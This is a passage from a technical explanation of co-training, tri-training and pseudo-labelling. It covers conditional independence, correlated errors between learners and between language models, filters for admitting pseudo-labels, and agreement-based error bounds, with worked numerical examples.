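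Once α and β are known, a partial check of conditional independence needs no more labels. If the views are conditionally independent, the teacher should label between β and 1 − α of the pages containing any given word as positive. In the example, this rate would range from 12% if none of those pages is a course page to 28% if all of them are. For a word found only on the pages of programming courses, the teacher that recognises only those courses would have a rate of 56%. One common word with a rate this far above 28% is enough to refute the assumption, but finding no such word doesn't confirm it.

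Blum and Mitchell call it somewhat plausible that the two views are independent within each class, since different people usually write a page and the links to it. But they add that their theorem can be read as a reason to doubt this assumption. If it held, any course page could occur with any link text ever used for a course, so an operating systems page would be as likely as a poetry page to have a link reading "poetry seminar". The unlabelled pairs would then fall into two unconnected blocks, which is rare in real data. A learner could find the classes from such blocks without any labels, and would need only a slight hint about which block is positive.

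Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, argued that the assumption is very restrictive and that real data typically violate it. He replaced it with a limit on how dependent two rules may be. Within one class, let b1 and b2 be the two learners' error rates, both below one half. Abney measures how much knowing one learner's answer shifts the probabilities of the other's, and allows this quantity to be as large as

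b2(1 − 2b1) / (2·b1(1 − b1)).

When the learners share more mistakes in the class than chance would produce, Abney's formula limits the shared mistakes to at most half of the second learner's mistakes there. For example, if each learner is wrong on 20% of a class, both would be wrong on 4% of it under independence, while Abney's limit is 10%. Under this limit, the learners disagree on the class at least as often as the first learner is wrong there, so disagreement is still a usable warning of mistakes. The guarantee is weaker than Blum and Mitchell's because it relates error to agreement without ensuring that a student can reach any desired accuracy.

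### What happens on real data

The shared errors estimated earlier from Wang and Zhou's 2007 experiments give a rough idea of how independent real pairs of learners are before co-training. Among the datasets in those experiments, only the course pages have two natural views.

Two conditionally independent learners can have a shared error above e1 × e2 if both err mainly on the same class, so comparing s with e1 × e2 is not quite a fair test of conditional independence. If all their mistakes fall in a class that makes up a fraction p of the data, the shared error is e1 × e2/p. The third column gives the largest shared error that conditional independence allows, given the size of each class.

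| Data set | e1 × e2 | Most that conditional independence allows | Estimated s | Share of the better learner's mistakes that the other also makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course pages | 0.027 | 0.12 | 0.087 | 58% |
| Mushrooms | 0.029 | 0.06 | 0.141 | 84% |
| Chess endgames | 0.030 | 0.06 | 0.091 | 66% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.187 | 0.36 | 0.334 | 77% |

On the mushroom and chess data, the two algorithms share more mistakes than conditional independence could explain, however the mistakes are divided between the classes. The course pages and the tic-tac-toe data are compatible with conditional independence. On the tic-tac-toe data, both learners could be misclassifying most of the smaller class. Settling these two cases would require error counts for each class.

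All four pairs share far more of their mistakes than Wang and Zhou's limit of one in four. Yet at least one learner's error fell by a fifth or more on every data set except tic-tac-toe, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The overlap also predicts the size of the gain poorly in these runs. The mushroom learners shared the most mistakes, yet one cut its error by a fifth and the other by a quarter. Some of that gain may have come from training on confident pseudo-labels, which can help even a single learner.

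Nigam and Ghani tested the value of a feature split in *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* (2000). When the features had a natural, independent split, algorithms that used it did better than algorithms that ignored it. When there was no natural split, co-training with a manufactured one could still do better than algorithms that used no split. Wang and Zhou add that the second result requires features so redundant that either half is enough to identify the class. Long texts often meet this condition because many different words indicate the same topic.

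Splitting the features artificially can also do harm. In *Weakly Supervised Natural Language Learning Without Redundant Views*, Ng and Cardie applied co-training to a language task with no natural split and compared it with two methods that keep the features together: self-training, and expectation-maximisation with feature selection added. Expectation-maximisation alternates between estimating label probabilities and refitting the classifier. Both methods beat co-training and were less sensitive to their settings. Splitting the features always weakens each learner, and it helps only if the learners make different mistakes. For data without natural views, self-training on all the features is therefore a baseline that co-training should have to beat.

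### Language models as teachers for one another

Using one language model to label data for another seems to be an easy way to get a second learner. Different companies train the models on data they choose separately, so the models' mistakes might differ.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer to the questions that both got wrong.

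| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | If wrong answers were picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second exceeded the random rate. Some overlaps had an obvious cause. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. A practitioner who paired these two for diversity would have gained almost nothing from the second model on those questions.

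Choosing models from different companies makes their mistakes only somewhat more independent. In a regression on the Helm data, a shared company raised the rate of identical wrong answers by only 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a much larger effect. The regression predicts a rate of 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, against 60% for an average pair. On the Hugging Face data, however, a shared company added 7 points, a shared base architecture added 8, and a one-standard-deviation increase in both models' accuracy added about 5.

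These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. If two models are both wrong on 10% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, then 6% of questions get the same wrong label from both, and comparing the models' answers will not expose the error. Using random choice as the baseline also makes the correlation look stronger, because most questions have one wrong option that is more tempting than the others, to people as well as to models. Mistakes in the answer key could add to the effect of accuracy, since two good models that both answer a wrongly keyed question correctly are counted as sharing an error.

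Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They start from error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen if their mistakes were unrelated:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), where expected = (1 − e1)(1 − e2) + e1·e2.

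Correcting for chance agreement matters because accurate models often agree even when their mistakes are independent. Two such models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions. In the notation used for shared error, k = 2(s − e1·e2)/(e1 + e2 − 2·e1·e2), which is zero when the models' errors overlap as much as chance would produce. Goel and colleagues extend k to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the models' probabilities. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its own band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that an unusual architecture may not be enough to avoid it.

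Goel and colleagues also tested whether the similarity between teacher and student affects training. Four small teacher models (1 to 3 billion parameters) each labelled data for three larger students (7 to 9 billion) on 15 language tasks. Students gained less from teachers that had been more similar to them before training (correlation −0.85). Much of that correlation reflects accuracy, because a teacher far better than its student is both less similar to it and more useful. With the accuracy gap held constant, the correlation was −0.35, which is modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

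On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy and their teachers at 79.2%. Training on the teachers' labels raised the students to 82.5%, compared with 86.3% when they trained on true labels. Goel and colleagues then examined the questions that only one of two models answered correctly, the teacher or the student trained on true labels. When only the teacher was wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was still right 71.9% of the time, so it avoided most of the teacher's mistakes on questions it had the knowledge to answer. It was right 42.2% of the time when only the teacher was right. The gain therefore came from both the student's knowledge and the teacher's, and two models with the same knowledge and the same gaps would gain little from each other's labels.

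The models in both studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, and much more accurate ones have appeared since. If the trend has continued, today's leading models share a larger fraction of their mistakes. They can still be wrong together less often, because they make fewer mistakes overall. Two models that are each wrong on 20% of examples and share half of their mistakes are both wrong on 10% of examples, while two that are each wrong on 5% and share four fifths of their mistakes are both wrong on 4%. The second pair will teach each other less, but it starts with fewer mistakes that neither model can correct. Someone who wants accurate labels should compare candidate pairs by how often both models are wrong, as well as by how different they are.

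Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A third model's answers therefore can't replace clean labels when measuring how much two other models' mistakes overlap.

### Estimating shared error before starting

Measuring the overlap between the learners' mistakes requires a random sample of examples that people have labelled and that is kept out of both training sets. The sample must come from all the unlabelled data, not just from the examples on which the learners are confident. Researchers run both initial learners on the sample and count, separately for each true class, how often each learner is wrong and how often both are wrong on the same example.

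Suppose the sample has 400 pages with the following results.

| True class | Pages | Learner 1 wrong | Learner 2 wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course page | 100 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Other | 300 | 15 | 30 | 3 | 1.5 |

The last column is the product of the two error counts divided by the number of pages in the class. The estimated shared error is 15/400, or 3.75%, about half of which would be expected under conditional independence. Nearly all of the excess comes from the course pages. Independent learners with these error counts would share 12 or more mistakes on course pages only about 0.2% of the time. On the other pages, the learners shared 3 mistakes where 1.5 were expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Error consistency is 0.32 for course pages and 0.07 for the rest.

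The counts also show that one direction of teaching is riskier than the other. On course pages, learner 1 makes 12 of learner 2's 20 mistakes, which is over Abney's limit of one half, so disagreement there (26 pages) understates learner 1's 30 mistakes. Learner 2 makes only 12 of learner 1's 30. It is worth reading the 12 pages that both got wrong. If they have something in common, such as an unusual layout or a single department, the loop will probably spread that mistake, and a few clean labels from that group would help more than the same number chosen at random.

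To measure only the shared error on a two-class task, people need to label only examples on which the learners agree, because exactly one learner is wrong whenever they disagree. The shared error is the fraction of these agreed examples that both learners get wrong, multiplied by the rate of agreement, which can be measured on unlabelled data. With more than two classes, this procedure measures only the shared mistakes where both learners give the same wrong label, which comparing their predictions cannot reveal.

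A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the shared error. If both learners are wrong on 10 of 200 random examples, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4% to 9%. Finding no shared mistakes in 200 examples shows only that the rate is probably below 1.5%. Blum and Mitchell's experiment began with 12 clean labels, which is far too few for this test, and someone who has 400 may do better to train on most of them. A smaller sample can still rule out a bad pair. If both learners are wrong on 10 of 50 examples, the shared error is almost certainly at least 10%, and looking for another second learner takes less work than testing this pair by running the loop.

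## Deciding which pseudo-labels to admit, and how many

A loop doesn't have to use every label its teachers produce. Choosing which labels to admit is the easiest way for a practitioner to control the noise rate, but it also determines which kinds of example the student is trained on.

### Confidence thresholds

Most loops begin with a confidence threshold. The teacher gives each class a probability, and its guess enters the training set only if the highest probability reaches some value, such as 0.95. Amini and colleagues explain that this assumes a classifier makes most of its mistakes near its decision boundary, where its confidence is low. If so, raising the threshold lowers the noise rate. But a very high threshold relies heavily on confidence scores from a model that has seen few clean labels, and it still admits wrong labels that the model is confident about.

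According to *Teacher-Student Learning Paradigm for Tri-training* (2019), a fixed threshold works well only while the share of correct labels stays high. Some methods in Amini and colleagues' survey instead admit the most confident fraction of the pseudo-labels and increase that fraction on a schedule, for example by a fifth of the unlabelled data at a time. The schedule admits more pseudo-labels even if the classifier has not improved.

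Another method in the survey applies to classifiers that take a vote among many rules. For each threshold, it computes an upper bound on the error rate among the labels that would pass, then picks the threshold with the lowest bound. It did better than fixed thresholds on several multi-class problems. However, the bound is tight only when most mistakes have low confidence, so the method still depends on the original assumption.

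Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026), in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, tested a threshold of 0.95 on photographs of the sky in seven groups, such as clear, cumulus and mixed. They took a network pretrained on ordinary images, fitted its last layers to a few clean labels, and had it label the rest of a 10,000-image training set once. They had the true labels, so they could check every pseudo-label. They also trained a control from the same starting point for the same number of extra updates, using only the clean labels. The figures below are averages over five runs, and the fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

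| Clean labels | Pseudo-labels admitted | Share correct | Wrong labels admitted | Test accuracy compared with the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,418 | 94.6% | 185 | −0.33 points |
| 299 | 4,260 | 97.4% | 111 | −0.65 |
| 500 | 5,122 | 96.6% | 174 | −0.36 |
| 1,000 | 5,207 | 97.6% | 125 | 0.00 |
| 2,001 | 5,051 | 97.3% | 136 | +0.12 |
| 3,999 | 4,000 | 97.7% | 92 | −0.18 |

Training on thousands of pseudo-labels, nearly all correct, gave no consistent gain. With 100 clean labels, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.6% after training on the pseudo-labels, but it rose to 65.0% in a control where the extra training used only the clean labels.

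Bou Dagher and colleagues attribute this mainly to which images passed the threshold. With 100 clean labels, the threshold admitted 72% of the unlabelled clear skies but only 4% of the mixed ones. Clear skies made up 45% of the admitted images, about twice their share of the pool. Only a third of the few admitted "mixed" labels were correct, although the average across all admitted labels was 94.6%. The student mostly received more examples of what it could already classify.

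A second cause may be that the test images differ from the unlabelled pool in ways that a model can learn little about from the pool's pseudo-labels. Counting both admitted and rejected guesses, the first model was right on 76% to 89% of the pool, depending on the number of clean labels, but on only 63% to 73% of the test images. The two sets contain different shares of each group, but this can explain at most 7 points of the gap, so they must differ in other ways too.

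Two features of Blum and Mitchell's web-page experiment work against the bias towards easy examples. One is the small random pool. At the start, 776 pages were unlabelled, so choosing the 4 most confidently classified from all of them would have taken the top 0.5%. Choosing 4 from a random pool of 75 takes the top 5% of that pool, which should give more typical pages but somewhat noisier labels.

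The other is a fixed number of labels per class, which stops an easy class from supplying most of the labels. This requires a rough idea of the class shares, and it can force in wrong labels. To admit mixed skies in proportion to their share of the pool, the sky-image model with 100 clean labels would have had to admit about 119 of them, when even its most confident "mixed" labels were usually wrong.

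People can also label the hard examples by hand. Bou Dagher and colleagues built a set of 1,000 clean labels by repeatedly choosing the images the model was least confident about. The F1 score for mixed skies was 0.50 with this method, compared with 0.39 when they chose images at random within each class. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 71.8% compared with 71.5%.

Even a separate threshold for each class can be too coarse. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang, 2026) examines labels from GPT-3.5, an older language model, on a network of research publications. In the "Database" class, 64.7% of the labels were correct, but when items in the class were grouped by similar content, accuracy ranged from 81.0% in one group to 21.6% in another. About 78% of the labels in the second group were therefore wrong, and a student can begin to copy a region's mistakes once half of its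 labels are wrong, if the mistakes follow a pattern.

Their remedy raises the threshold where labels seem unreliable. If τ is the usual threshold for a class, an item in a given group must reach

τ + α(1 − R),

where R is the estimated reliability of that class's labels in the group and α sets how strongly it counts. They estimate R without clean labels, from how often the language model gave the same label to an item's neighbours. The weakness is that neighbours also agree when the model mislabels a whole group in the same way, so R can be high exactly where the danger of copying is greatest. A few clean labels from each group would be a useful check.

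The full method, which also corrects labels later, beat the strongest earlier method in eight of ten settings. The effect was smaller when Thapaliya and colleagues changed only the noise estimate.

### Limiting the number of wrong labels

A confidence threshold doesn't limit how many labels a round may add. *Enhancing Supervised Learning with Unlabeled Data* (Goldman and Zhou, 2000) was an early attempt to weigh the number of added labels against their noise. It co-trained two different learning algorithms on the same features, so it didn't need two views. Each algorithm had to divide the examples into groups that it treats alike, as a decision tree does with its leaves. The method decided which pseudo-labels to trust by repeated cross-validation on the clean labels, which is slow and gives unstable results when clean labels are few.

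Zhou and Li's tri-training (2005) replaces the cross-validation with a third learner. Each learner starts from a different random sample of the clean labels. When two of them agree on the label for an unlabelled example, the third receives it as a pseudo-label. Tri-training discards these pseudo-labels after each round and labels the examples again.

Before a learner accepts a batch, the batch must pass a test, which Jia, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Semi-Supervised Electronic Nose Learning Technique*, and Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Tri-Training Algorithm for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Density Editing and Cross Entropy Evaluation*, both set out. It starts from Angluin and Laird's sample-size rule, m = C/(ε²(1 − 2η)²), where C depends only on the number of candidate rules and on δ. Rearranging gives

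C/ε² = m(1 − 2η)².

The error ε that the rule guarantees therefore falls whenever m(1 − 2η)² rises. A training set with l clean labels and u pseudo-labels, a fraction e of them wrong, has m = l + u and η = e·u/(l + u). Let u′ and e′ be the size and error rate of the previous batch. If e and e′ are below one half, the new training set is certain to score higher when

u > u′  and  e·u < e′·u′.

The first condition makes m larger. The second means the new batch contains fewer wrong labels than the old one, so η is smaller. If a batch is large enough but contains too many wrong labels, the loop keeps a random subset of it.

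Suppose the last batch had 100 labels with an error rate of 20%, so 20 of them were wrong. A new batch with an error rate of 15% may hold at most 133 labels, because 0.15 × 133 is just under 20. With 100 clean labels, some possible batches compare as follows.

| Batch | Wrong labels | Noise rate η of the whole set | m(1 − 2η)² | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 20% (the last batch) | 20 | 10% | 128 | |
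| 133 at 15% | just under 20 | 8.6% | 160 | admit |
| 400 at 15% | 60 | 12% | 289 | cut to 133 |
| 400 at 20% | 80 | 16% | 231 | reject |
| 400 at 35% | 140 | 28% | 97 | reject |

Under the rule behind the test, admitting all 400 labels at 15% would cut the guaranteed error by a third, and even 400 labels at 20% would be an improvement. The test is much stricter because Angluin and Laird assume independent mistakes. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows that the same sample size is enough when the learner has to estimate the noise rate while learning, but that result is also about random noise.

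When a teacher's mistakes follow a pattern, limiting the number of wrong labels limits how many examples support that pattern, so the simple test is arguably safer than the full formula. The test still doesn't prevent copying, since a batch of 133 exceeds the 100 clean labels and is past the copying threshold. It also compares each batch only with the one before, so a bad first batch loosens the limit on the second.

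The larger problem is that tri-training's estimate of e is too low. It counts the two teachers' mistakes on the clean examples where they agree, but the teachers trained on those examples. In the first round, each teacher's random sample leaves out about 37% of the clean labels, and about 14% are missing from both samples. With 100 clean labels, that is 14, and finding no mistakes among them is compatible with an error rate of up to 19%. After its first update, each learner trains on all the clean labels, so none remain unseen.

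If both teachers fit every clean label, the estimated error is zero, so a batch of any size passes the test. Every later batch then fails, because the estimate can't fall below zero. Estimating the error on held-out clean labels removes the bias, but the estimate is still imprecise. With 100 held-out examples and a true error rate of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the fall from 20% to 15% in the example could easily be due to chance.

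In *Revisiting Tri-training of Dependency Parsers*, Wagner and Foster (2021) dropped the test when they applied tri-training to neural networks that analyse sentence structure, because they expected such networks to overfit the clean data too heavily for the estimate to be useful. They also noted that a neural network's accuracy varies from one training run to the next, so a rule that requires a lower error every round can stop the loop too early. They report that Guo and Li found faults with the test and the error estimate in 2012 and proposed two modified versions, one of which improved results in 19 of 33 comparisons and the other in 29.

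Accuracy can still rise substantially when the test is used. Jia and colleagues used a version with more than three learners to identify three indoor pollutants from gas-sensor readings. With half the training labels hidden, accuracy rose from 74.2% to 97.0%, compared with 98.5% when no labels were hidden. The conditions were favourable, though, because they had measured each gas 12 times at every concentration, so most unlabelled readings probably had close matches among the labelled ones.

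Zhao and colleagues add another filter because tri-training makes many labelling mistakes in its early rounds, when its learners are still weak. They mark a pseudo-label as suspicious if too few of the example's nearest neighbours share it, and they leave examples in sparse regions unlabelled. This should catch isolated mistakes but, like Thapaliya and colleagues' reliability estimate, is likely to miss a cluster of examples that share the same wrong label.

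### Agreement between learners

Tri-training also uses agreement as a filter, and the value of this filter depends on how many mistakes the teachers share. On a two-class task, the noise rate of the agreed labels is s/(1 − d), the shared error divided by the rate of agreement. If each teacher is wrong on 20% of examples, the results are:

| Shared error s | Examples on which they agree | Noise rate of the agreed labels |
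|---|---|---|
| 4% (what chance would produce) | 68% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 80% | 12.5% |
| 16% | 92% | 17.4% |
| 20% (the same mistakes) | 100% | 20% |

When the filter works worst, it admits the most labels.

Selecting by agreement also favours easy examples. Wagner and Foster required two parsers to agree on every detail of a sentence, and in early trials the parsers rarely agreed on long sentences. Short sentences would therefore have dominated the pseudo-labels. To save computation, Wagner and Foster removed all sentences of more than 40 words or punctuation marks from the unlabelled data, which left the student with no pseudo-labels for sentences that long.

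Many agreed labels also tell the student nothing new, because it would have given the same answer. Wagner and Foster describe a variant of tri-training in which a student accepts a label only if it disagrees with both teachers. These labels are more useful but noisier. Take three learners that are each wrong on 20% of examples in a two-class task, with independent mistakes. Out of 1,000 examples:

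- All three agree on 520, and 8 of those labels are wrong (1.5%).
- The two teachers agree and the student differs on 160, and 32 of the teachers' labels are wrong (20%).

So the noise rate on the examples that could change the student's predictions is back to that of a single teacher. The batch still contains 128 labels that correct the student's mistakes and only 32 that would make it worse. Wagner and Foster compromised on sentences where all three learners agreed by giving each sentence to one learner picked at random.

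### Exchanging low-loss examples

Co-teaching, a 2018 method for learning from noisy labels, trains two neural networks that choose examples for each other. In each small batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss (the penalty for contradicting the given label) is lowest, and the other network trains on them. The networks keep nearly every example at first, then reduce the share they keep over the early passes through the data until it matches the estimated share of correct labels.

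Low-loss filtering relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, a wrong label usually conflicts with the pattern and so has a high loss. The filter can therefore remove scattered mistakes, but not mistakes that form a pattern themselves. In the region that the student got wrong in the earlier worked round, it would keep the 40 wrong pseudo-labels and discard the 10 clean labels. A loop that filters pseudo-labels this way should exempt the clean labels.

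The exchange helps only while the networks differ. Two networks with different random starting weights make somewhat different mistakes, so one may reject a wrong label that the other would have kept. But as they train on each other's selections, their predictions converge. Once they rank examples by loss in nearly the same order, each receives almost the same examples it would have selected itself, so the exchange becomes self-training with a filter.

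Co-teaching+, the 2019 successor, is designed to delay the networks becoming alike by first discarding every example on which they agree. The networks then exchange the lowest-loss examples from the rest, as before. This keeps the networks different for longer, but it leaves fewer examples to learn from, and it can't correct a mistake that both networks already make, because the examples they agree on are discarded.

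Other methods get diversity from other sources, consistent with Wang and Zhou's argument that the source doesn't matter. In *Tri-net for Semi-Supervised Deep Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues initialize three parts of a network using slightly altered labels, and later fine-tune them on clean labels to make them differ again.

Withholding some clean labels from each parser makes the parsers more diverse, but it can also make them less accurate. Wagner and Foster compared ways of giving their three parsers different training data, and scored them by the percentage of words that a parser attached to the right word with the right grammatical relation. The average score was 73.1 when each parser trained throughout on a random sample that missed some clean labels, and 74.9 when all three used every clean label and differed only through the randomness of training. Giving each parser every clean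 label at least twice, and a random half of them a third time, added variety without losing labels, but raised the average only to 75.0.

### Soft labels and weights

The method of Arazo and colleagues (2019) admits a pseudo-label for every unlabelled example, unlike the rules so far, which reject some. It addresses what they called confirmation bias, in which a network fits its own wrong pseudo-labels and grows more confident in them. A confidence threshold then gives little protection, because the wrong labels pass it. The method refreshes all the pseudo-labels after every pass through the data. To limit the damage from wrong ones, it uses the predicted probabilities as labels, guarantees a minimum number of clean labels in each batch, and trains on blends of pairs of examples and their labels, a technique known as mixup.

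A soft label gives a probability for each class. If a teacher gives a page a 60% chance of being a course page, a hard label treats it as certainly a course page. The soft label trains the student towards "course page" with weight 0.6 and away from it with weight 0.4, for a net weight of 0.2. In general, the net weight is 2p − 1, where p is the teacher's probability for the class it rates most likely. Soft labels therefore reduce the effect of low-confidence mistakes, but a wrong label with a probability of 0.99 keeps 98% of its weight. In self-training, soft labels also have little effect at first, because they don't change a student that already gives the same probabilities as its teacher.

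Guaranteeing clean labels in each batch gives them more weight. Suppose there are 100 clean labels and 4,900 pseudo-labels. A random batch of 100 contains 2 clean labels on average, and 13% of batches contain none. If every batch must have 25 clean labels and 75 pseudo-labels, each clean label comes up about 16 times as often as each pseudo-label. This is still not enough to prevent copying, because at least half of every batch has to be clean to stay below the copying threshold.

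The training objective in Amini and colleagues' survey gives the same control more directly. It averages the penalties separately over the clean labels and the pseudo-labels, then multiplies the pseudo-label average by a weight γ. The batches above correspond to γ = 3, and the copying threshold is at γ = 1. Copying can still happen below that threshold, because a network trained repeatedly on the same 100 clean labels can memorise them and copy the teacher everywhere else.

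Weighting has only modest experimental support. Wagner and Foster repeated their clean data until it matched the pseudo-labelled data in size. The average score changed by between −0.05 and +0.29 points across four languages and two parsers. They had already given the clean labels extra weight, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from the first few repetitions.

In 2026, Thapaliya and colleagues tested a more elaborate correction that adjusts the loss according to how often the labelling model confuses each pair of classes. Adding it to their method reduced accuracy by an average of 1.9 points across five data sets. They suggest that a single set of confusion rates corrects too little in the groups where the labels are worst. For the language-model labels they studied, admitting labels according to their local reliability worked better than applying one correction everywhere.

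### Relabelling each round

Blum and Mitchell's co-training loop keeps every pseudo-label permanently, so labels from the earliest, weakest classifiers stay in the training set for all later rounds. Tri-training avoids this by relabeling the data each round, although a classifier that has already learned a mistake will usually repeat it.

Discarding old labels can also make a model worse. Wagner and Foster compared parsers trained only on the latest round's pseudo-labels with parsers trained on those from all rounds so far. Keeping all the labels improved results by 0.3 to 0.8 points in all eight comparisons. But each round labelled a new sample of sentences, so keeping old labels also meant more training data. The comparisons therefore can't show whether keeping old labels is better than relabelling the same sentences with a later model.

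After each round of training, Thapaliya and colleagues' method replaces an item's label only if the new model predicts a different label and enough of the item's labelled neighbours have the label it predicts. The method requires more agreement from neighbours where the original labels seem reliable. Between 83% and 98% of all changes came in the first round. Across the ten settings, 56.8% of the changes produced the correct label, and in nine of the ten, the changes made the labels more accurate overall. Because the remaining changes ended in a wrong label, a practitioner who adds such a step should check a random sample of its changes against clean labels before running it again.

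## Estimating error from agreement on unlabelled data

If two classifiers' views are conditionally independent, their disagreement rate on unlabelled examples puts an upper limit on the error rate of each. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) proves this bound, which a practitioner can compute for a particular pair of classifiers. Blum and Mitchell's theorem guarantees that a student can learn from a weak teacher, but it doesn't estimate how well a given student has learned.

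### Rules that may abstain

The theorem covers partial rules, which either label an example or abstain. For example, a rule might label a web page "course page" if a link to it contains "syllabus", label it "other" if a link to it contains "my advisor", and otherwise abstain. The error of a partial rule is the probability that its label is wrong when it gives one. A classifier that abstains below a confidence threshold is also a partial rule.

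Letting a rule abstain can make its accuracy easier to detect. Suppose that on a balanced two-class task, a rule labels 1% of pages and is always right on those. If it had to guess at random on the rest, it would be wrong on 49.5% of all pages, and only a large sample could distinguish it from a coin toss. If it abstains instead, the theorem can show, given enough unlabelled data, that nearly all its labels are correct.

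### The bound for each class

Suppose a page rule and a link rule label examples in a task with K classes. We can bound the page rule's error on class j using the unlabelled examples that the link rule puts in class j and on which the page rule doesn't abstain. Let nj be the number of these examples, and rj the share that the page rule labels differently.

The sampling term σj allows for the chance that the sample is untypical:

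σj = √[(B ln 2 + ln(2K/δ)) / (2nj)].

Here B is the number of bits it takes to write down both rules, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The adjusted agreement margin gj is the share of examples on which the rules agree, minus the share on which they disagree, minus twice the sampling term:

gj = (1 − rj) − rj − 2σj.

If gj is positive for every class, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the page rule's error rate on the true members of class j that it labels is at most

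(rj + σj) / gj.

Swapping the two rules gives a bound for the link rule.

As an example, suppose each rule is a list of about nine words, each with the class it indicates. If the words come from a vocabulary of 1,000 and there are two classes, each entry takes about 11 bits, and B is roughly 200. With a disagreement rate of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is:

| Unlabelled examples nj | Sampling term | Bound on the error rate |
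|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.267 | above 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.085 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.14 |

The bound includes B because it holds for all pairs of rules at once, so the same unlabelled data can be used both to select the rules and to test them. For a neural network with millions of parameters, B would be large enough to make the bound useless. Testing a finished pair of classifiers on fresh unlabelled examples removes B from the formula. With 1,000 examples, the sampling term then falls to 0.047 and the bound to 0.21.

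Dasgupta and colleagues also proposed an algorithm that grows two such word lists from a few seed rules, adding one entry at a time to lower the bound. They didn't test it, and they say the independence assumption is at best approximately true in practice.

### Why agreement points to the true label

Under conditional independence, the two views are related only through the true class, so if two rules that use different views agree much more often than chance, both must be tracking the class. For example, suppose that the link rule labels 1,000 pages "course page", and the page rule contradicts it on 100 of them. Within each true class, the link rule chose these pages using information unrelated to the page rule's features. Ignoring sampling error, the page rule therefore assigns each label to them at the same rate as to the rest of the class.

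1. The page rule labels 90% of these pages "course page". This is an average over the true classes, so there must be at least one true class in which the page rule gives that label more than half the time. The same argument applies to every other label. Two labels can't both have more than half of the same class, so each label has a true class of its own.
2. Some of the 1,000 pages may belong to a class that matches a different label. The page rule contradicts the link rule on more than half of those. With only 100 contradictions in total, there can be at most 200 such pages, which leaves at least 800 in the matching class.
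3. Even if all 100 contradictions fall on those 800 pages, the page rule's error rate on the class is at most 100/800, or 12.5%.

For a disagreement rate r, the same steps give r/(1 − 2r), which is the theorem's bound when unlabelled data are unlimited.

This bound is looser than necessary because steps 2 and 3 each count all 100 contradictions. The disagreement rate r is an average of the page rule's error rate on the matching class, which is below one half, and its rates of contradiction on the other classes, which are above one half. That error rate therefore can't exceed r. The last column below gives the actual error rate in the simple case where both rules are equally accurate on two classes of equal size.

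| Disagreement rate r | Theorem's bound r/(1 − 2r) | Tighter bound | Error rate in the simple case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.05 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.053 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.18 |

Once r reaches one third, the theorem's bound is 1, which any error rate satisfies. In *A Survey on Multi-view Learning*, Xu, Tao and Xu (2013) state a simpler form of the result, that the overall rate of disagreement is at least as large as either rule's error rate. This follows on a two-class task because, if the rules have error rates a and b within a class and their mistakes there are independent, they disagree on a fraction a + b − 2ab = a + b(1 − 2a) of that class, which is at least a whenever a is below one half.

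### Putting names to the classes

Agreement shows that each label corresponds to one true class, but not which one. If two accurate rules both swapped "course page" and "other" everywhere, they would agree as often as before but be wrong on nearly every page. Unlabelled data therefore determine the classes only up to a renaming, and clean labels are needed to identify which class is which.

A few clean labels are enough to choose the correct naming. Suppose the rules are right on 90% of pages under the correct naming and 10% under the reverse. A single clean label points to the wrong naming 10% of the time, while a majority vote over five does so about 0.9% of the time. According to *Fast Co-Training under Weak Dependence via Stream-Based Active Learning* (Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the number of labels needed for this step grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, however accurate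 the rules have to be. With more than two classes, the clean labels must cover every class except perhaps one.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses a simulation to test a method that estimates how common a class is from a language model's repeated judgments, accounting for the correlation between them. The true share was 30%. When the simulated model accepted non-members more often than members, the estimate without labels was 30 points too high on average, because it moved towards 70%, the share with the two classes swapped. Labelling 10% of the items removed nearly all of this bias. Without labels, the method has to assume that the model accepts members more often than non-members by a clear margin. When the model accepted members only 20 points more often, the estimate was still 21 points too high.

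Two rules that label every page "other" also agree perfectly. The theorem excludes them because it requires a positive margin for every class, and these rules never use the label "course page".

### When both learners make the same mistakes

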